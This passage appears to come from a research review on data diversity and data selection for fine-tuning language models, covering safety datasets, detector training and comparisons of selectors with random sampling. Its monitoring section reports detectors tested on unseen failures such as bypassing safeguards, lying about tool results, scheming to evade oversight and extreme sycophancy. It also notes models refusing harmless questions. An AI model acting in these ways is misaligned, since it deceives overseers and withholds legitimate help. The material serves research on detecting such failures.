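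*DIVE* (2026) tested language models that use tools. It increased the training data from 12,000 to 48,000 examples while keeping the kind of task fixed and limiting the tools to search and web browsing. The extra data did not make up for the lack of variety when the models faced new tasks and tools, and it could even widen the gap on most of the unfamiliar benchmarks. This test is more realistic than string rewriting and leads to a similar conclusion about quantity.

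*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) studied variety in the wording of prompts. Earlier research had found that models fine-tuned on games kept following the original instructions after the instructions had changed. The paper trained models on varied prompts for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and for an arithmetic card game. The models then did much better with unseen versions of the instructions. A model can ignore the instructions and still get the right answer if they are the same in every training prompt, but not if they vary.

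The intervention worked because it varied the part of the input that the model had been ignoring. Collecting more puzzles with the same prompt would have made the dataset larger and, by some measures, more diverse, but it would not have addressed the problem. Developers can't tell from general diversity scores which kind of variety a model needs.

However, Havrilla and colleagues list several studies in which more diversity was associated with worse performance. In one of them, two measures of instruction diversity poorly predicted performance on chat tasks similar to the training data. This contradicts the other results less than it seems to, because a varied dataset of a given size includes examples that aren't needed for familiar tasks.

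### Safety data: many categories, few controlled tests

Developers also want a model to behave safely when it gets a kind of harmful request that its training data didn't cover, so they try to make many safety datasets varied. But a varied dataset can be effective for reasons other than its variety.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources, removed duplicates, and had DeepSeek-R1 write answers that reason about an explicit safety policy. GPT-4o then graded the answers, and only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three criteria.

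To reduce these to 1,000, they multiplied the share of the data from each example's source by the share in its safety category (such as privacy or self-harm), and repeatedly removed the example with the largest product. If an example's source makes up 20 percent of the data and its category makes up 25 percent, the product is 0.05. They did not remove examples from a source or category with a below-average share. This method improves balance across known categories but ignores how much examples within a category differ.

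Across five models, tuning on the 1,000 examples raised the average share of safe responses from 54 to 94 percent. On WildJailbreak, which contains harmful requests written to get around a model's safeguards, the share rose from 55 to 90 percent. So tuning on a small dataset can make models respond more safely even to requests that are quite different from those in the dataset.

The experiments don't show that diversity was responsible for the better results. Wang and colleagues compared their data with a less carefully reasoned dataset and with lower-graded examples of their own, and models trained on either did worse. They didn't train on 1,000 equally good examples from a single category or source, which would have isolated the effect of diversity. The test requests may also belong largely to the same eight categories as the training data.

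Training only on harmful requests also made the models start refusing harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Adding up to 915 harmless requests with a similar structure raised the share of these questions the models answered from 69 to 78 percent, but lowered the share of safe responses from 94.0 to 90.3 percent. Here too, it helped to add a specific kind of example that the dataset had lacked.

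### Diversity in synthetic data for safety detectors

Many developers run a separate detector that flags harmful or misleading outputs. Such detectors need examples of bad behaviour, which well-trained models rarely produce. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) generated such examples by steering a model towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination or answers that contradict a given source.

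Stronger steering produced the intended behaviour more often, but made the responses less coherent and usually more alike. The researchers replaced the bad examples in existing training sets with steered ones and trained a detector on each version. For three of the four behaviours, all except toxicity, the best steered data gave a better detector than data from prompting a model to misbehave. But only 41 of the 136 steered datasets did so.

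One recommendation is to choose the steering strength by a score that combines success, coherence and diversity, but the evidence for including diversity is thin. For answers that contradict their source, the combination of success and coherence had a correlation of −0.05 with the detector's performance. Adding diversity raised this to between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on the measure, but coherence alone had a correlation of 0.60. For sycophancy, adding diversity changed the correlation from 0.38 to between 0.35 and 0.43.

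In a follow-up that steered a single layer, the correlations for the combined score were 0.62 to 0.65, but without the corresponding figure for success and coherence alone, we can't tell how much diversity contributed. Diversity also varied with steering strength, coherence and length in all of these experiments, so none of them isolates the effect of diversity.

Each detector was tested on the same behaviour and data source it had trained on. The study shows that varied synthetic data may help with a known problem, but it doesn't test whether a detector trained on several kinds of bad behaviour recognises a new one.

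### Unseen kinds of failure

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained their own detectors on about 85,000 conversations that deliberately left out seven kinds of failure. These included bypassing safeguards, lying about a tool call's result, writing insecure code, extreme sycophancy and scheming to avoid oversight. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of ordinary safe conversations.

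A detector based on Gemma 2 9B caught 91 percent of unsafe conversations of the kind it had trained on, but only 31 percent on average across the seven new kinds. Its detection rate on the new kinds ranged from zero for insecure code to 83 percent for replies that try to control the user.

To see whether more varied training would help, they added failures to the training data. Adding one kind sometimes improved detection of another, but this could simply mean that the two are similar. Training on one form of deception about tools, for example, helped with the other form. The researchers therefore compared two ways of using the remaining six kinds to detect a seventh:

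- In the "union", six detectors each train on the original data plus one kind of failure, and a conversation counts as caught if any of them flags it.
- In the "all-but-one" version, a single detector trains on the original data plus all six kinds.

Both approaches can benefit from similarity between failures, but only the second learns from all six kinds together. If the second does clearly better, it has learned something from that variety that the separate detectors couldn't.

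It did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but the two versions were about equal on most of the other failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that diverse training data helps with some unfamiliar failures, but not reliably.

Each of the six detectors in the union may flag 1 percent of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6 percent, which makes it easier for the union to catch failures. But the all-but-one detector trains on more examples in total, so its advantage might come partly from the quantity of data. A comparison with equal numbers of training examples and equal false alarm rates would be more informative.

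This is the most direct evidence on unfamiliar harms, but it supports only a weak claim. It also concerns detectors, which classify finished conversations. Varied training could help a chat model, which has to respond safely, more or less than it helps a detector.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues add a second check that measures how unusual a conversation is compared with the training data. Combining two such checks with the Gemma detector raised the average detection rate across the seven new kinds from 31 to 39 percent. But the most effective single check flagged 98 percent of harmless conversations in Swahili, a language missing from its training data. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples reduced this to 8 percent.

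## Do selectors beat random sampling?

Most of the gains in the previous sections are over a random subset of the same size. They often disappear when researchers with no selector of their own rerun the comparison. The best recent selectors do beat random sampling on the Tulu 3 pool, but mainly on tests scored by a model judge. Quality scores and longer examples seem to explain more of that gain than diversity does.

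### Why random subsets are hard to beat

A random subset roughly keeps the pool's proportions. If 1 percent of a large pool is about statistics, a random 10,000 examples will usually contain between 80 and 120 on statistics. The same is true of every other property of the data, including ones nobody measured, and random sampling takes almost no computation. A selector that ranks examples by a score also favours whatever else raises the score. For example, IFD is meant to find instructive examples, but the instructions it picked from one large pool averaged only 42 tokens.

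Random sampling's weakness is that it can miss rare content. If one in 10,000 examples involves a particular kind of task, a random subset of 10,000 examples has a 37 percent chance of missing that kind of task entirely.

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested whether random sampling succeeds because it keeps the pool's proportions. They compared random sampling with five scores that favour difficult examples, on three sets of multiple-choice questions and two models. To measure how well a subset represents its pool, they clustered the embeddings and compared each cluster's share of the subset with its share of the pool, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that stays finite when the subset misses a cluster.

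Random subsets had the lowest divergence in every setting, and lower divergence was associated with higher accuracy (correlations of −0.71 to −0.90). However, these correlations seem to combine subsets ranging from 1 to 75 percent of the data. Larger subsets tend to resemble the full data pool more closely and to train better models, so size may explain part of the relationship.

Pandia and colleagues also built a selector that makes as many clusters as the budget allows and takes one example from each. It did about as well as random sampling on the single-task datasets and better on Tulu 3 at small budgets. The gain on Tulu 3 makes sense, since a small random sample of a mixed pool is more likely to miss some kinds of example.

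### Six selectors on two large pools

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, suspected that selectors look good partly because researchers test them on small pools from a single source. They reran six selectors on OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and on the English part of WildChat, about 440,000 of its million real conversations with ChatGPT.

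Four of the selectors score examples one at a time. LESS uses the examples' gradients, IFD and cross-entropy use how hard the response is to predict, and SelectIT uses the model's own ratings. The other two aim for diversity. DiverseEvol picks examples far from those already chosen, and ZIP picks examples that compress badly together. Each of the six selected 10,000 examples, and Xia and colleagues drew five random subsets for comparison. The table shows averages over five benchmarks with checkable answers.

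| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, worst run | 57.04 | 51.64 | 58.52 | 52.79 |
| Random, best run | 59.26 | 54.01 | 59.55 | 54.35 |
| LESS | 55.50 | 50.79 | 53.81 | 53.52 |
| IFD | 55.13 | 48.69 | 57.43 | 53.08 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 51.79 | 58.72 | 51.15 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.02 | 47.59 | 60.39 | 54.10 |
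| DiverseEvol | 59.58 | 53.45 | 59.70 | 52.06 |
| ZIP | 58.76 | 52.89 | 60.50 | 54.59 |
| Selection by length | 58.20 | 56.23 | 58.58 | 55.51 |
| All data | 59.73 | 57.17 | 61.65 | 54.58 |

Five of the six selectors' 24 results beat the best of five random runs. About four would do so by chance, because a sixth random run would have a one-in-six chance of beating the other five. Ten results were below the worst random run, so as a group these selectors did worse than random sampling.

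Xia and colleagues also ran a significance test, and no selector came close to a significant improvement over random sampling (the lowest p-value was 0.30). That test is weak evidence because it pools scores from different benchmarks. The random scores for Qwen2 on OpenHermes range from 33 to 83 across benchmarks, so the test would be unlikely to detect a real gain of two points.

The test of DiverseEvol was also not quite fair. The original method adds one example at a time, but that would have required over a terabyte of memory, so the tested version chose a whole batch at once.

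### Diversity against quality, and the effect of length

The two diversity selectors did better on average than the other four, and Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality. To test this, they clustered OpenHermes and took the highest-scoring examples from each cluster instead of from the whole pool. This improved six of eight results. The largest gains were for cross-entropy, at 3.2 points on Qwen2 and 4.9 on Llama3.

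Even with clustering, all eight results were below the average of the random runs, so clustering mostly recovered performance that had been lost by selecting on scores. On Qwen2, the entire gain from adding clustering to cross-entropy selection came from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 55 to 81 percent, about the level of a random subset.

"Quality" also has an unusual meaning here. The four scores measure difficulty, uncertainty or influence, and none uses an outside judge to rate how good an answer is. Xia and colleagues left out selectors that do, such as DEITA, because of their cost. Their conclusion therefore doesn't contradict the ablations of TAGS and H-MSAE, in which DEITA's quality scores contributed more than diversity.

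On Llama3, selecting by length worked better than any of the six selectors. Xia and colleagues clustered the pool and selected examples from each cluster by token count. On Llama3 this beat the best random run by 2.2 points on OpenHermes and 1.2 on WildChat, but on Qwen2 both scores were within the range of the random runs. They suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long texts. A subset of long examples also contains more text to train on, and they did not compare subsets with equal numbers of tokens.

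### Selectors that don't transfer

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested whether a selector that works in one setting also works in a similar one. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from Alpaca, Dolly, WizardLM's data or FLAN, a collection of academic tasks. They compared random sampling with DEITA, Cherry (a selector based on IFD), choosing the longest responses, and choosing examples by ChatGPT's quality ratings.

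Only DEITA beat random sampling consistently, and only on AlpacaEval. Cherry was the best selector on Dolly with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who ran a trial with 5,000 would have picked the wrong selector for 10,000. Some of this reversal may be noise, because Dolly has only 15,000 examples and any two subsets of 10,000 share at least half their contents.

The ranking also changed with the test. At the largest budget, selectors that did well on AlpacaEval tended to do slightly worse on IFEval, although both are supposed to measure instruction following. Random sampling came last on MMLU, but its average score across a larger group of knowledge and reasoning tests was competitive.

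Diddee and Ippolito built a "strict random" baseline by removing every example that any selector had chosen and sampling from the rest. Models trained on these leftovers did worse than the others in most tests. The selectors therefore seem to pick out useful examples, but a subset made up only of their choices is not reliably better than a random mixture.

### Selecting hundreds of thousands of examples

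In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied data selection at the scale of real chat models. They rebuilt the data pools for Tulu 2 and Tulu 3 without the developers' downsampling, which gave 5.8 and 4.8 million examples, and tested on seven benchmarks.

The method they favour, RDS+, needs sample questions. It embeds these and the pool with a language model, then cycles through the questions, adding the pool example most similar to each. The sample questions normally come from the same benchmarks as the test questions, but are not the same questions. To test RDS+ without this advantage, Ivison and colleagues also took sample questions from Arena-Hard, which is not one of the seven benchmarks.

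| Training data | Tulu 2 pool, 326,000 examples, Llama-2-7B | Tulu 3 pool, 939,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 74.6 |
| Random, balanced by source | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| IFD | 35.7 | not reported |
| RDS+, samples from the benchmarks | 50.9 | 76.1 |
| RDS+, samples from Arena-Hard | 50.4 | 67.3 |

Balanced random sampling draws equally from each source dataset until the smaller ones run out. On the Tulu 2 pool, this added 3 points without a selector, probably because Open Orca alone makes up 71 percent of the pool. On Tulu 3, it made no difference. Of the six selectors that Ivison and colleagues tested on the Tulu 2 pool, only RDS+ and one other embedding method beat balanced random sampling.

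RDS+ has a clear lead when it selects data using examples that resemble the tests. With samples from Arena-Hard instead, it kept most of that lead on Tulu 2 but fell 7 points behind random sampling on Tulu 3. It is therefore a good way to prepare a model for known tasks but a risky way to build a general model.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz et al., 2026) independently tested RDS+ on five tasks, using Llama-2-7B and budgets of 500 to 10,000 examples. RDS+ did best on school mathematics at every budget. On other tasks, random subsets often matched or beat popular selectors, especially as the budget grew.

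Nayak and colleagues also ordered the pool by similarity to the target task, split it into tenths and trained a model on 500 examples from each. With RDS+ embeddings, the closest tenth did not reliably give the lowest loss on the target. For BBH, the reasoning test, the farthest tenth gave the lowest loss. Gradient similarity, as used in LESS, predicted the loss much better, but lower loss did not always mean higher test scores.

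### The head-to-head on Tulu 3

The newest broad comparison is in the H-MSAE paper of November 2026. Cui and colleagues used their own method, seven rival selectors and random sampling to each select 50,000 of about 939,000 Tulu 3 examples. They then tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on each selection and averaged the scores over nine benchmarks.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
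|---|---|---|---|
| Random 50,000 | 43.33 | 55.54 | 57.33 |
| Full pool | 44.68 | 57.15 | 56.51 |
| InsTag | 43.80 | 57.06 | 58.82 |
| QDIT | 45.02 | 56.84 | 60.39 |
| MIG | 45.32 | 57.39 | 60.63 |
| H-MSAE | 46.31 | 58.18 | 61.61 |

Selectors do much better in these results than in those of Xia and colleagues. Including the four selectors not shown, 20 of 24 results beat random sampling. The exceptions are ZIP at all three sizes and DEITA at 4B.

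Each figure is from a single training run, and the researchers who ran the comparison also designed H-MSAE, the method that won. The random-sampling result at 8B also looks wrong. The 8B model trained on random data scored 67 on MMLU and 70 on GSM8K, while the smaller 4B model trained on random data scored 72 and 83. If the 8B model had matched the full-data model on those two tests, its average would have been about 59.3. H-MSAE's lead over random sampling would then shrink from 4.3 points to 2.3, and random sampling would move ahead of InsTag.

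The selectors' leads over random sampling on this pool also vary between laboratories. On Llama-3.1-8B, MIG beat random sampling by 3.5 points in Chen and colleagues' own experiments but by only 0.5 points in Cui and colleagues' rerun, which used the same budget and benchmarks. InsTag scored below random sampling in both.

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement with Xia and colleagues, who used only tests with checkable answers. On tests scored by a model judge, H-MSAE beats random sampling by 4.1 to 4.3 points at all three model sizes. On tests with checkable answers, it leads by 1.7 points at 1.7B and 1.0 at 4B (the 8B figure depends on the suspicious run). MIG leads random sampling by less than half a point on these tests at the two smaller sizes.

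Other studies fit this pattern. In Diddee and Ippolito's experiments, DEITA succeeded consistently only on AlpacaEval, which uses a judge. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, IFD had the lowest average but beat balanced random sampling by 14 points on AlpacaEval. Selection may do more to teach models a style of answer that judges score highly than to improve their abilities.

### Effective rank and quality

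Cui and colleagues also measured the average quality of five of the subsets and their effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that the embeddings fill. Let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ be the singular values of the matrix of embeddings, which measure how far the set extends along each of several perpendicular directions. The usual definition is

$$\text{eRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

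If the embeddings extend equally far in two directions, the effective rank is 2. If they extend three times as far in one direction as in the other, it is 1.75. Effective rank uses the same formula as the Vendi score, but with singular values instead of eigenvalues.

The last column of the table averages each method's scores on the three Qwen3 models.

| Subset | Average quality | Effective rank | Average model score |
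|---|---|---|---|
| H-MSAE | 4.99 | 158.15 | 55.4 |
| MIG | 4.60 | 149.13 | 54.4 |
| InsTag | 4.05 | 154.10 | 53.2 |
| DEITA | 3.78 | 150.12 | 52.3 |
| Random | 3.85 | 156.07 | 52.1 |

The random subset has a higher effective rank than the InsTag, DEITA and MIG subsets, but models trained on those three performed slightly or clearly better. The MIG subset has the lowest effective rank and produced the second-best models. Ranking the five subsets by quality gives almost the same order as ranking them by model performance. The rank correlation with performance is 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for effective rank. With the correction to the 8B random run, the quality and performance orders would match exactly.

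Five subsets are too few to be conclusive, and their effective rank varies by only 6 percent. Both measures also favour H-MSAE, which selects examples with the same quality scorer and learned its features from the same kind of conversation embeddings. The simplest explanation is still that InsTag and MIG beat random sampling because they pick better examples, even though their subsets are less diverse by effective rank.

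The earlier experiment on Qwen3-4B supports this reading, since quality alone gave about two thirds of the gain over random sampling when the mix of lengths was fixed. The mix of lengths also seems to help, as random sampling scored 55.54 in the main table but 56.64 with H-MSAE's mix. Of H-MSAE's total 3.3-point lead, about 1.1 points came from length, 1.5 from quality and 0.7 from covering more features. The figure for length is the least certain, because it compares a single run with an average of three.

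On this model, ranking by quality within a fixed mix of lengths also beat MIG, by 58.14 to 57.30 over three runs each. This method uses no tags, graph or measure of diversity.

Supporters of tags can reply that effective rank measures the wrong kind of diversity. Chen and colleagues argue that distances between embeddings may not capture the intent of complex instructions. Adding one example of a new intention also raises tag coverage as much as adding a thousand would, but it hardly changes the effective rank of 50,000 embeddings. InsTag's original subset covered all of its pool's tags, while a random subset of the same size covered about 72 percent, so a selected subset can easily be more diverse than a random one by tags and less diverse by embeddings.

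This reply shows that the subsets that InsTag and MIG select may be diverse in a way effective rank doesn't measure. It doesn't show that this diversity improved the models. Showing that it did would require an experiment that varies tag coverage while holding quality and length fixed.

### Selection cost against more training data

Comparing subsets of equal size ignores the cost of choosing them. Ivison and colleagues estimate that a training step takes about three times as much computation per token as reading the text once. They train for two epochs and count two readings of the pool for RDS+. If $D$ is the number of selected examples and $P$ the size of the pool, a developer could instead spend the same computation on training with

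$$D + \frac{P}{3}$$

random examples. A single reading should be enough, which would reduce $P/3$ to $P/6$.

A fair comparison for 10,000 examples selected from the pool of 5.8 million is therefore a random subset of between one and two million. Ivison and colleagues estimate that RDS+ starts to justify its extra compute only when it selects about 326,000 examples.

In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) trained more than 600 models to compare selection methods at equal total compute. The selectors they tested all choose data that resembles a known task. Computing an example's gradient takes about as much compute as training on it, so a gradient method such as LESS uses at least one full epoch's worth of compute before training starts. With 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, low-compute methods that compare words or small embeddings gave better results for the same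 total compute.

The compute-heavy methods became worthwhile when a 7-billion-parameter model selected data for a 70-billion-parameter one. Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model must be about 5 times as large as the selecting model for perplexity methods to be worthwhile, and about 10 times as large for gradient methods. Reusing the gradients across tasks also reduces the compute per task, but LESS had to be used for about 20 different tasks before it beat the lighter methods.

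Selecting data from a small pool can cost more than training on all of it. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that running DEITA cost about twice as much as training on all of Alpaca, Dolly or FLAN, and that Cherry cost six to seven times as much. DEITA was cheaper than full training only on the larger WizardLM pool.

Of the diversity selectors run on Tulu 3, MIG took over 36 hours on one GPU and H-MSAE took about 7. Ivison and colleagues needed about half an hour on one GPU to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples. At that rate, the model could be trained on roughly 730,000 more examples in the time MIG took, and about 150,000 more in the time H-MSAE took. These figures are rough because the hardware and training settings differed.

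Whether the extra data would help depends on the model. All three Qwen3 models scored lower when trained on the full pool than on either MIG's or H-MSAE's subset, so more random data would probably not have matched the selectors. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* also reports that 70,000 selected examples beat a full pool of 2 million by 0.7 points.

On Llama-3.1-8B, however, Cui and colleagues' full-data model scored 53.59, while the best selector scored 51.83. The full-data model led H-MSAE by the most on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, by 9 to 12 points. A developer tuning that model once would have done better to skip selection and train on more data. Selection is easier to justify for developers who tune many models, because they can use the same subset for all of them.
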